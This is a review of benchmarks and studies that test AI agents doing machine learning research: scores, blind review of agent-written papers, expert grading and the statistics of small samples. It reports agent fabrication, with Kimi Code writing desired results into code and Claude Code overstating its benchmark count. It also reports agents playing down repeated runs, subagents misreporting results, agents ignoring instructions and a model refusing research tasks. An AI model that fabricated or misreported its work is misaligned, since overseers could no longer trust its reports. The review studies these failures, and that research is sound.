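| Optimization and theory | 41.3 | 50.1 | 42.9 | 45.4 |
| Robotics | 41.7 | 45.6 | 31.9 | 21.1 |
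| Deep learning | 41.3 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 31.6 |
| Language models | 43.7 | 35.0 | 43.8 | 34.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.2 | 28.2 | 26.9 | 12.4 |
| Time series | 42.8 | 29.8 | 34.7 | 19.5 |
| AI for science | 43.3 | 28.2 | 34.4 | 23.1 |
| Trustworthy learning | 45.6 | 27.6 | 33.5 | 39.4 |

At least one agent beat the human average in four of the 12 domains, though the margin in the language model domain was only 0.1 points. Testing and revising raised Opus 4.6's average score from 28.1 on its first test to 36.0 on its final submission, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 26.5 to 34.9.

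The agents had the complete code of the human methods, so they could have matched the best one by submitting a copy. Scores below 42.6 therefore mean that the agents' own changes usually lowered performance. But most new methods that people propose also fail to beat the best existing one, and the human methods used here were the most successful from a whole field. No person attempted the tasks under the agents' limits of 20 actions and three tests. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

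Lyu and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, one asking agents to invent a method and the other asking them to engineer improvements to an existing method. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well with both, while the other models did better with the engineering version, especially after several rounds. Experts who examined the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods they had seen and presented the combination as new. Agents rarely introduced new components, and usually didn't explain why those components should help. For GPT-5.4 and the two weakest models, code that more closely resembled the stronger human methods also tended to score higher.

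### More search, computing and information

Lyu and colleagues tested whether more attempts would close the gap with human methods, using four approaches on a few of the faster tasks. In three of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro made many independent proposals, ran more rounds of experiments, or suggested changes for an evolutionary search that kept and varied the best programs. The fourth updated an open model's weights using the results of its experiments. More proposals and more rounds helped on simpler tasks, but the gains soon levelled off. On a complex deep-learning task, neither matched the best human method.

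The evolutionary search and the extra training used results from only two of a task's three settings, and Lyu and colleagues hid the third. Scores in the two visible settings held steady or rose, while scores in the hidden one fell. The search had found changes that suited the visible settings but did not carry over, as had happened with some of Gallego's kernels.

In another experiment, Lyu and colleagues gave agents more control over their computing in five tasks on training language models. An agent normally gets three full-sized tests with a model of 345 million parameters. In place of the first two, the agent got the same amount of computing to divide as it liked among models of four sizes. The smallest had 51 million parameters, and the budget was enough for about 13 runs of it on the usual amount of data. Researchers at AI companies work this way because trying every idea at full scale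 would cost too much, and they have to judge which small-scale results will hold at full scale.

Most agents did worse with this freedom than with the fixed tests. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of its budget. Opus 4.6 used much more of its budget and still did worse. Lyu and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents lack the judgment to choose informative experiments. A shortage of computing power is unlikely to explain the result, since the agents had the same amount as before, though the comparison covers only five tasks.

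More information did not help much either. Lyu and colleagues gave agents a web search tool, detailed explanations from the papers behind the human methods, or textbook background. The gains were generally modest and similar to those from ordinary rounds of testing and revision.

### ResearchGym and its one successful run

Early tests of this kind had much smaller budgets. *MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) turned machine learning research competitions into tasks for agents. Each attempt took around five hours and cost about $2, according to a comparison in *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026). MLRC-Bench measured how well the agents' proposed methods performed, whereas earlier evaluations of automated research, such as that of the AI Scientist, a system meant to carry out whole projects, had relied on a language model to judge the work.

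ResearchGym builds its tasks from five papers highlighted at machine learning conferences in 2025. Garikaparthi and colleagues kept each paper's data, scoring code and baselines but removed its new method. They blocked 160 web addresses connected with the papers and limited web searches to material from before October 2024. An agent based on GPT-5 tried each task three times, with 12 hours, one GPU and $10 in model fees per attempt.

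| Task and metric | Average of three runs | Best run | Best baseline | Published method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new classes without forgetting old ones, accuracy | 30.75 | 80.42 | 86.75 | 88.01 |
| Processing materials-science text, Micro-F1 | 14.08 | 42.25 | 83.50 | 84.90 |
| Finding the text that matches an image, recall | 37.42 | 58.95 | 60.65 | 63.35 |
| Explaining time-series predictions, CPD (A) | 0.329 | 0.589 | 0.448 | 0.463 |
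| Explaining time-series predictions, CPD (Z) | 0.337 | 0.525 | 0.573 | 0.602 |
| Reusing experience in reinforcement learning, return | 580 | 1,407 | 3,395 | 4,102 |

Only one of the 15 runs beat the best baseline on its task's main score. This run, on the time-series task, also beat the published method overall, but on only one of the two metrics. It scored 27% higher than the published method on CPD (A) and 13% lower on CPD (Z), where it also scored below the baseline. Garikaparthi and colleagues average the two ratios, which puts the run 7% ahead. Anyone publishing these results would have to explain why the second metric got worse.

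The agent's usual results were far worse than its best ones. Garikaparthi and colleagues call this a gap between capability and reliability. On the task of learning new classes, the best run reached 80% accuracy, while the average was 31%. The best runs did not improve when given twelve more hours and another $10, and the agent mostly kept retrying things. Neither Claude Code with Opus 4.5 nor Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex reached the baseline on any of the five tasks, although Claude Code came within half a percent of it on one.

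Garikaparthi and colleagues also tried to separate ideas from execution by giving the agent a short description of the published method's central idea. On the reinforcement learning task, the agent understood the hint and planned a suitable program to generate artificial experience for training. But the program never generated any, and the agent's final score was 71, compared with the paper's 4,102. On the time-series task, the agent failed to submit a valid main result. On the materials task, the hint raised the agent's score to 83% of the published result, from 49% in its best earlier run.

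None of the hinted runs reached the baseline, so Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that execution was a bigger bottleneck than ideas. The data support a weaker version of this conclusion, because on three of the five tasks the hinted run did much better than the average run without a hint, which suggests that knowing what to try helped. But each task had only one hinted result, and results varied so much between runs that the difference could be luck.

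The agent also tried few distinct ideas. In more than 20 runs on the task of learning new classes, it always added small trainable parts to the model and penalized changes to whatever seemed important for earlier classes. The methods had different names but were minor variations on one another. The agent usually settled on an approach early, often one suggested by the baseline code, and seldom looked for others in the literature, even though the instructions strongly encouraged it to.

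Some execution failures were simple. One agent sent more than 55 messages checking on a training job without noticing it had stalled. Garikaparthi and colleagues added a tool for running experiments in parallel, which made things worse. In one run, the agent saw empty log files, assumed three jobs had failed and cancelled them after 52 minutes.

*InnovatorBench* found similar weaknesses in models of the same generation, including GPT-5 and Claude 4. Its 20 tasks cover work on language models, such as filtering training data and designing loss functions or rewards. The agents showed promise on tasks that were mainly coding but struggled with changes to algorithms, where a small error can ruin a run. They were also impatient and managed computing resources poorly. They took more than 11 hours to reach their best results.

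A newer test suggests that the problem remains. FrontierML, which the company Synthetic Sciences released in November 2026, has 25 research challenges and gives agents 12 hours with H100 GPUs. Agents have to design their own experiments and ways of measuring progress. All five models tested fell below the target, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* report.

### How much the search strategy matters

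Some of these failures might come from how the scaffold searches rather than from the model. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested this by running six research agents three times each on 18 tasks, for a total of 324 runs. Every agent used GPT-5.4, the same code editor and 100 experiments per run, so the agents differed only in their strategy for choosing the next experiment.

The score is the improvement over a baseline on unseen test data, divided by the full range of the metric, so an improvement of 19 percentage points in accuracy counts as 0.19. Results below the baseline count as 0. The second version of the AI Scientist, which explores a tree of possible programs in four stages and keeps a journal of what it has learned, had the highest average, 0.193. Karpathy's much simpler autoresearch loop averaged 0.192. The other four agents scored well below these two, and the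 lowest-scoring one used a more theoretically grounded form of tree search. Strategy therefore made a real difference with the same model, but more complicated strategies did not reliably score higher.

The simple loop did best on tasks where many small changes helped, and got stuck where most changes failed. Zou and colleagues therefore built a seventh agent that starts with the simple loop and switches to exploring several directions at once when progress stops. It beat the other six, but they designed it after seeing how the others had done, so the result needs to be confirmed on new tasks.

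Agents that improved early and moved far from the starting code in a consistent direction tended to finish with better scores. The variety of their solutions and the amount they spent were not significantly related to their scores. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2025) had emphasized broad exploration in an earlier *FML-bench* paper. The later study can't settle whether exploring broadly helps, because it shows only which behaviors were associated with success. It also has no human competitors, so a better strategy can raise an agent's score without showing that the agent has come closer to human researchers.

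### What counts as a new method

The benchmarks share an aim but reward different things.

| Benchmark | What earns a good score | What limits gains from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| InnovationEval | A large share of SDPO's gain | People read the transcripts and discount gains from reruns |
| MLS-Bench | Beating rebuilt human methods in several settings | Edit limits, fixed training settings and a cap on model size |
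| ResearchGym | Beating the baselines, and ideally the paper | Blocked web pages and an AI auditor that looks for cheating |
| FML-bench | Improving on one baseline | A fixed list of editable files and unseen test data |

An agent can succeed on FML-bench by tuning the baseline well, without inventing anything. This is partly true of ResearchGym as well, whose auditor checks for cheating but not for originality. MLS-Bench rules out much ordinary tuning, but a lucky combination of two human methods would still count if it beat both. Only InnovationEval took away credit for borrowed ideas, which required people to compare the agents' reasoning with earlier work.

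A stricter definition of novelty would also exclude some published research. The method in the paper behind ResearchGym's time-series task is a variation on an established technique called integrated gradients, as were four of the five methods the agent proposed for that task. SDPO builds on distillation, an older way of training one model to imitate another. These papers were worth publishing because each presented a particular variation and evidence that it worked. Automatic scoring can test part of that evidence, but someone still has to judge whether the variation is interesting.

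## What do agents produce when a research question has no automatic score?

Agents can turn an open question into a complete paper with real experiments, but experts have found the research weak. In one 2026 study, agents attempted the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the attempts and rejected both, although the agents had done nearly all the engineering without help. Another study, from May 2026, found none of 117 agent-written papers good enough for a leading conference, and many contained numbers that did not match their own data. A few agent-written papers passed blind review in 2025, but an acceptance is weak evidence of research ability when nobody knows how many other papers failed.

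### Passing blind review

When there is no automatic score, one way to evaluate an agent's paper is to send it to conference reviewers who don't know who wrote it. For *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) submitted three papers written by that system to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The workshop received 43 submissions. Reviewers knew that some might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance. Yamada and colleagues then withdrew it, as they had agreed with the organizers beforehand.

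The paper tested whether a neural network handles new combinations of familiar parts better if training penalizes abrupt changes in how it represents successive inputs. The penalty did not help. The reviewers liked the clear account of this failure, which suited a workshop about negative results. They mainly criticized the weak justification for the method and the narrow range of experiments. When Yamada and colleagues inspected the code, they found a more basic problem. About 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets.

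People also chose which papers the reviewers saw. Yamada and colleagues picked three of the system's roughly 40 ideas, had it carry out each one several times, and submitted the best manuscript for each. They wanted to know whether the system could ever produce an acceptable paper, not how often. One of the three was accepted, which is a low rate for a workshop. Workshops typically accept 60 to 80% of submissions, and the main conferences accept 20 to 30%. Yamada and colleagues thought none of the three was good enough for a main conference.

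In 2025, Zochi, a system from the company Intology, had a paper accepted at the main conference of ACL, a leading venue for research on language processing. The paper describes an automated way to get chatbots to break their safety rules over several messages. The main conference accepted 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions, or about 20% (ACL, 2025). In its announcement, *zochi publishes a paper*, Intology calls Zochi the first AI system to pass peer review independently at a top-ranked conference. However, Kirgis and colleagues report that people helped to prepare the manuscript and respond to the reviewers.

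Agents write papers cheaply, so a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. Like any best-of-k result, an acceptance shows that a system can sometimes satisfy reviewers, but not how often.

Luck also plays a large part in review. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS machine learning conference had two committees judge the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Reviewers also don't check every detail. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found that nearly 300 papers published at ACL and two similar conferences in 2024 and 2025 cite work that does not exist.

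### Checking papers against their code

Reviewers who see only a manuscript can't tell whether the experiments took place as described. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, examined this problem with ResearchArena, a simple scaffold in which an agent carries out a whole research project. The agent receives short guidelines and the name of a field, such as computer vision or compiler optimization. It then chooses an idea, plans and runs experiments, and writes and revises a paper. Three agents took part. Claude Code ran on Opus 4.6, Codex used GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code used K2.5, a model from the company Moonshot AI. Each made three attempts in each of 13 fields, which produced 117 papers at about $9 per paper.

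Zhang and colleagues first gave the papers to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool that reads only the manuscript. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45 out of 10, between the averages for 100 rejected (5.34) and 100 accepted (5.59) human papers from ICLR 2025. But a score close to the human average means little, because the tool barely separates accepted human papers from rejected ones. Its averages for the two groups differed by only 0.25 points, while human reviewers' averages differed by 1.52. Its written reviews also favoured accepting 52% of the rejected papers.

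All three agents then reviewed every paper, with access to its code, logs and results. Two of the study's authors also checked each paper against its files.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the manuscript alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with code and data | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Paper does not match its files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fake or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
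| Underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Work does not match the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

The drop in scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second review used different reviewers and instructions. Its reviewers also differed widely in strictness, with Codex giving the 117 papers an average of 2.9 and Kimi Code giving them 5.7. No human papers went through this review, so it's unclear what a good one would score. No agent's paper averaged more than 6, and the pass mark was 8, but that mark was strict, since the accepted ICLR papers had averaged only 6.54 with human reviewers. The study's own check is more convincing, because it compares the numbers in a paper with the results file and so doesn't depend on how strict a reviewer is.

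Zhang and colleagues describe three ways the experiments failed, of which fabrication was the most serious. In one paper on image models, Kimi Code wrote the desired results into its program and added random variation to them to produce fake measurements. In a study of compilers, Claude Code claimed to have used 87 benchmarks, but its files supported only 20.

Many papers were underpowered: their experiments were too few or too small to support a conclusion. They typically used one small dataset, one model size or one random seed. The guidelines' instruction to fix the random seed may have encouraged this. Codex rarely invented results, partly because it attempted so little, and it often called its papers pilot studies.

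In other papers, the agent's work did not match its plan, for instance because it never ran a baseline it had promised. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, about 13 per paper, and had this problem most often. Agents also tended to compare their methods with old baselines and sometimes overlooked the most relevant earlier work. One Claude Code paper on data cleaning closely resembled an existing study but did not cite it or include it as a comparison.

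Faster GPUs did not improve Codex's scores. When Zhang and colleagues reran its projects in the eight fields that need a GPU, using H100s and a matched budget, the average score with code and data fell slightly, from 4.5 to 4.3. They conclude that computing power is not the bottleneck. This is plausible for Codex, which tended to plan small studies, but Zhang and colleagues did not rerun the other two agents.

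### The shadow evaluations

ResearchArena's agents chose their own topics. *Into the Unknown* (2026) points out that when systems do this, a weak paper may reflect a poor idea, poor execution or both. Kirgis and colleagues instead gave agents questions that experts had already found worth months of work. In their "shadow evaluation", an agent works on the central question of a strong paper that is not yet public, so the agent can't look up the findings. The paper's authors, who know the problem well, then grade the agent's paper as if they were reviewing it for a conference.

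Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper asks whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits that developers could measure and control by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The TabPFN paper is about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical or financial records. Its goal is an alarm that sounds when new data makes such a model less accurate, but not when the data changes in harmless ways. The alarm has to work before anyone knows the correct answers.

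Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It had six days, $3,000 in model credits, additional credits for GPUs, its own virtual computer and full internet access. The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set budgets they considered sufficient.

The team intervened in three ways. It patched a bug that kept crashing the sessions. It extended the five-day deadline by a day after the agents handed in drafts that their own reviews rated "weak reject". It asked the agents to rewrite their papers because the drafts were very hard to understand.

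| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

The Personas agent trained models to be formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious or technical. It found that changing the weights gave no better control than an existing method that adjusts the model's internal activity as it runs. David Africa, who co-wrote the original paper, objected that the traits seemed hand-picked and that the main measure might be circular, because the agent had trained models on text typical of a trait and then counted words typical of that trait.

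The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model. When none worked, it concluded that no internal signal could. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He agreed from experience that those signals don't work, but said their failure can't rule out others. The agent also proposed an alarm based only on the model's predictions, which Nguyen thought copied earlier methods. The alarm's score for telling harmful changes from harmless ones fell from 0.76 on artificial data shifts to 0.60 on real ones, where guessing would score 0.5.

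### What the agents did well

The agents did all the engineering except fixing the OpenClaw bug. They ran hundreds of experiments, retrieved outside reviews by email and supplied code to reproduce every result. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent traced the problem to a missing system directory and fixed it.

Africa and Nguyen were impressed by the agents' literature reviews, although the agents' final papers cited fewer works than the originals (16 compared with 52 for Personas, and 36 compared with 69 for TabPFN). They also said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Training a model on harmful answers can make it misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. The agent found that training a model on only the style of such answers did not have this effect, a finding Africa considered significant.

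Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to tell a better story. Subagents misreported results to the main agents five times, but the main agents caught every case. Their instructions to double-check work they had delegated to subagents may have helped. By contrast, there was fabrication in ResearchArena, and agents in InnovationEval omitted or played down their repeated runs.

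### Five failures in the logs

The agents showed poor judgment about what publishable research requires. They rejected their most ambitious ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and a comparison of three methods. After five hours it had some positive results with the first method, so it dropped the other two. The TabPFN agent settled on its main finding 40 hours earlier than planned. The scaffold had a rule against writing in the first 48 hours to prevent such haste, but a subagent could waive it.

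The agents were also uncreative when an idea ran into problems. They made smaller claims, whereas a researcher might reframe the question or design a stronger test. Africa observed that the Personas agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as it discarded each one. The study's coauthors disagree about the cause, and some blame an inability to abandon early conclusions more than a lack of creativity.

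Neither agent started again after its approach had failed. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It spent the remaining time, more than 100 hours, arguing that the alarm it had been asked for could not exist. It rarely handed the problem to a subagent with no memory of the failed attempts, though it could have. The task may have encouraged this behavior, because it required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had nothing worth publishing.

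The agents managed their resources badly. The Personas agent used just over a third of its model credits and the TabPFN agent about 40%, although both could check their spending at any time. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents have a poor sense of how much they can do in a few hours because they learned from text written by people, who work much more slowly.

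The agents also stopped following instructions. They acknowledged the rules about exploration early on but later ignored them. Each agent had one paid credit for refine.ink, the strongest outside AI reviewer available, but only one used theirs. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

### What the coauthors had predicted

Before the runs, twelve of the study's coauthors predicted the results, knowing the scaffold but not the questions. Their median estimate was a 30% chance of a paper that the original authors would rate at least a weak accept, though one person estimated 95%. Their median estimate was 60% for a lesser success, such as work that impressed the reviewers without becoming an acceptable paper. The finding that interested Africa came closest to this lesser success.

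Ten of the twelve respondents expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid, and seven expected creativity and judgment to be the main weakness. The logs supported both predictions. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about specific events expected an agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't fix, but the agents fixed almost every error. Seven of the eleven expected selective reporting. The team found no deliberate cherry-picking, although Africa thought the Personas agent had made some choices after seeing its results.

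### Good criticism, poor answers

Each agent could get criticism of its drafts from three outside AI reviewers and from a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. In 15 rounds of revision, the subagents never recommended acceptance. Two reviews raised the same objections as the human experts. One called the Personas traits hand-picked and "the friendliest possible case", and the other noted that six failed signals did not show that the model's internals were useless.

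The AI reviews listed these flaws among many minor ones, and the agents gave all the flaws similar weight. They answered fundamental criticisms by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, which disclosed the flaws more honestly but did not fix them. Both agents also relied too much on the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the lenient tool from ResearchArena, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Zhang and colleagues noticed that AI reviewers treat honesty about negative results as a strength in itself, which human reviewers would not.

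If AI reviewers could reliably judge research, developers could use their verdicts to train better research agents. Kirgis and colleagues do not conclude that AI reviewers are reliable, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. A proper test also needs good papers, such as the accepted ICLR papers in ResearchArena, and the Stanford tool did poorly on that test.

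Newer AI reviewers disagree with one another. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two models each reviewed five agent-written papers twice. Gemini 4 Argon gave an average score of 5.4 out of 10 and judged all five papers good enough for a workshop. Muse Wonder averaged 4.1 and clearly endorsed a paper for a workshop in only three of its ten reviews. AI reviewers also disagree about novelty. In *rTaste* (2026), a test of early-stage research judgment, two models searched the literature to decide whether 415 proposed experiments were new. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 93% of them distinct from existing work, and GPT-6.1 Sol labelled 72% distinct.

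### Possible bias, scaffold limits and a repeat run

The expert grades in the shadow evaluations may be biased. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were coauthors of the study. In a note he said he would leave out of a review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper misses the point of his own. A blind reviewer could not have held that against it. But the main criticisms, such as the hand-picked traits and the sweeping conclusion from a few failed signals, don't depend on preferring another approach, and they also appeared in the AI reviews.

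The scaffold is harder to dismiss as an explanation. A reader of *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology essay by two members of the team, commented that budgeting time and deciding when to stop exploring seem to depend on the scaffold as well as the model. The OpenClaw bug also forced 14 resets in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, each of which erased some of the agent's context. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the resets mattered much, since both papers failed in similar ways. The model's settings did affect its work, since in pilot runs with reasoning switched off, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote even less readable papers.

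The agents also had far less time than the original authors, who worked for months and used many more GPU hours. But the agents left more than half of their model credits unspent, and each had to answer only one question from a larger paper.

To test whether OpenClaw was the problem, the team repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The run used the "ultra" setting, which coordinates several agents. If the agent stopped with time and money left, a program gave it a new AI review and set it working again.

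This agent had the opposite budget problem and spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Most of the money went on trying out hypotheses before it began to test a promising one at a larger scale, and only a few hundred dollars remained for writing. Its paper again had underpowered experiments and no new contribution, and some figures were misformatted. It found and used a dataset with a real-world shift, though, whereas the OpenClaw agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. Since most of the failures recurred with a different model and scaffold, OpenClaw alone is unlikely to explain them. But both scaffolds are general-purpose, and one designed for research might do better.

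## How much can a few tasks, runs and experts show?

Experts graded only two agent-written papers in the shadow evaluations, InnovationEval has one target paper, and RE-Bench has seven tasks. Samples this small can show that something happened, such as an agent beating a group of experts, but give only a rough idea of how often it would happen again. The choice of tasks, experts and target papers also helps the agents in some cases and hurts them in others. None of these studies gave the same people and agents both kernel work and open-ended research under equal budgets, so the size of the gap between the two kinds of work is uncertain.

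### Records and the number of runs

Suppose an agent is exactly as good as a group of nine experts, so that its results on a task come from the same distribution as theirs. If the agent makes k independent runs, there are k + 9 results in total, and each is equally likely to be the best. The chance that the agent's best run beats all nine experts is therefore

k / (k + 9)

If an agent is no better than the experts, its chance of setting a record is 10% with one run, 50% with nine runs and 90% with 81 runs, so with enough runs it will usually set one. To bring the chance down to 5%, a single run would have to beat 19 experts, and k runs would have to beat 19 × k.

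A record is evidence that the agent is better only if readers know k, the number of runs. That number should include failed runs, runs with other models or scaffolds, and any pilot run that the developer would have announced if it had succeeded. The developer should also fix k in advance, because a developer who keeps running the agent until it beats the experts is likely to get a record eventually. METR warns that public accounts of agents' contributions to optimization problems are biased towards successes. Choosing the best result from several models has the same effect as choosing the best of several runs. In METR's kernel study, taking the fastest kernel by any model for each task raised the average speedup from 1.81x for o3-mini alone to 2.01x.

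The formula overstates the role of luck if the runs are not independent. An agent that keeps finding the same few tricks gets fewer independent chances than it has runs. Re-testing the winning program addresses a separate problem, measurement noise. When a NanoGPT solution appeared to make progress, METR re-ran it at least 40 times. This shows whether the program is really faster, but not how many attempts it took to find it.

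Selecting the best attempt can also favour people. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best expert attempt at each task as the baseline, out of three attempts on average. An agent exactly as good as the experts would beat the best of three expert attempts in only 25% of its runs.

### Many runs on a few tasks

With few tasks, one unusual result can shift the average a lot. If an agent scores 0.5 on six tasks and 2.0 on a seventh, its mean score is 0.71, up from 0.5 without the seventh. If experts scored 0.6 on every task, the agent would be ahead on average but behind on six of the seven tasks.

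More runs on the same tasks hardly help, because they show more precisely how the agent does on those tasks but provide no information about others. Measuring seven people's heights a thousand times each is a similarly poor way to estimate the average height in a country. The standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, makes this clear. For T tasks with R runs each, it is

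standard error = √(σ_task² / T + σ_run² / (T × R))

where σ_task is the standard deviation between tasks and σ_run the standard deviation between runs on the same task. The table uses an invented case where both are 0.5.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 70 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 1,000 | 7,000 | 0.19 |
| 70 | 1 | 70 | 0.08 |

Jaffe and Sherburn's main measure is the compute multiplier, the GPU time the best expert needed to reach a certain score divided by the GPU time the model needed. Opus 5.5 made six runs on each of seven tasks (it refused the eighth), and its multiplier was 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Most of the uncertainty came from the choice of tasks, because multipliers often differed between tasks by orders of magnitude. Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.72, but its interval ran from 0.75 to 3.70, so it may have been better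 or worse than the experts.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because Jaffe and Sherburn's calculation allowed for a different selection of tasks and model runs but held the experts' results fixed. A different group of 24 experts might have done better or worse.

Dividing tasks into parts does not solve the problem either. ResearchGym has 39 sub-tasks, but Garikaparthi and colleagues took them from only five papers, and an agent that misunderstands one paper's problem may fail all of its sub-tasks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated test results that cluster in this way. In small samples, ordinary error bars were too narrow, and a standard correction for clustering did not fix them.

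### Two rejections out of two

In the shadow evaluations, the original authors rejected both papers they graded. The observed success rate is 0%, but the true rate could be much higher. If an agent succeeds with probability p, the chance of two failures in a row is (1 − p)². The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)² = 0.05, so p = 1 − √0.05 = 0.78

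Two rejections are therefore compatible with a success rate as high as 78%. Despite this uncertainty, the usual formula gives error bars of zero width whenever every attempt fails. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives, including a Bayesian method that initially treats all success rates as equally likely. For two failures, that method gives an upper limit of 63%.

Ruling out a success rate above 10% would take 29 rejections in a row. Two rejections are only weak evidence against the 30% chance of success that the coauthors had predicted, since an agent with that success rate would fail twice in a row 49% of the time. The repeat run with GPT-5.6 Sol reused one of the two questions, so it adds no new question to the sample. InnovationEval has a single target paper, and one failure rules out only success rates above 95%.

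This calculation uses only the final verdicts, but the reviews and logs contain more information. Neither paper came close to acceptance, and both agents made similar mistakes, which makes a success rate near 78% hard to believe. But the calculation also assumes that the two questions were a random sample of research questions, and Kirgis and colleagues chose them deliberately.

### The choice of tasks, experts and target papers

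Researchers need tasks that they can score within hours or days, and this favours agents. Jaffe and Sherburn designed their tasks to be easy to check, and scoring typically takes less than ten minutes. METR looked for optimization problems with a clear metric, regular progress and cheap verification, and acknowledges that these criteria could make agents look more useful than they are. Much important work does not meet these criteria. For example, a company may have to spend millions of dollars to find out how well a new training method works on its largest models.

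Jaffe and Sherburn also tested how much agents depend on a visible score by withholding the scoring program, the validation data and the scores on four tasks. The compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5, though with only four tasks neither drop was statistically significant. No expert attempted these versions, so we don't know whether people's performance would have fallen as much.

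The choice of experts can favour agents too, since the engineers who attempted RE-Bench's kernel task may not have been kernel specialists. Limiting human attempts to a day also helps agents, because people may spend much of that day learning. One prolific NanoGPT contributor told METR that his first record took about 70 hours, far more than an eight-hour limit would allow, and that he spent most of that time learning the code and how to submit. His last record took about ten minutes, though he called that unrepresentative.

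Jaffe and Sherburn's experts had much longer than a day but were also learning during their runs. An automatic monitor rejected an average of 5.6 of their experiment descriptions per run, mostly for being too vague, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. The experts' rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten GPU hours than in the first ten. Rejected descriptions used no GPU time, so they may have had little effect on the experts' scores.

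The choice of target papers biases the comparison on open-ended research against agents. ResearchGym, InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations took their targets from projects that had succeeded, but most research ideas fail. The NanoGPT contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

Suppose one in ten projects by capable researchers turns out as well as the target paper. An agent exactly as good as those researchers, tested against two such papers, would then have an 81% chance of matching neither. A fairer baseline would be how often other experts match the paper when they start from the same question.

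The researchers' own views can also influence these choices. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. They say this could have affected how they designed the study and interpreted the results. They also caution that their findings may not apply to incremental questions that require less creativity.

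### Contamination, weak elicitation and old models

Contamination inflates agents' results, but choosing a starting point that avoids it can lead us to underestimate them. METR found contamination when it started agents from NanoGPT record 12, an old program that took about five minutes to train the model. Many later improvements to it were already public. METR therefore used the much newer record 78 for its main runs, but that program already included some improvements by agents, so there may have been fewer left for the next agent to find.

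Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, and weak elicitation makes agents look worse than they are. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, Opus 5.0 had a compute multiplier of 0.58 at low reasoning effort and 1.29 at maximum effort. Anyone who tested only low effort would have concluded that the experts were ahead. A scaffold that made the model keep thinking while its experiments ran raised the multiplier by another 38%, although the interval for the gain included zero.

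Developers can also restrict what a model will do. Kirgis and colleagues did not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research, and Jaffe and Sherburn left it out because it often refused their tasks. Owen and Bye did use Fable 5, so these restrictions may partly explain its failure on InnovationEval. The restrictions evidently don't affect all research tasks equally, since Fable 5 did best of 18 models in Prime Intellect's speedrun test.

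By the time a study appears, newer models have often replaced the ones it tested. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications, the newest model tested was typically about nine months old at publication. How much this matters depends on the measure. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled every three months since December 2025, which would be an eightfold increase in nine months. But the models' final scores relative to the experts' doubled only every 14.6 months, an increase of about 50% in nine months.

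An old result is still valid for the model that produced it, but people often wrongly apply it to AI in general. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) estimates that 52.5% of audited abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" instead of particular models.

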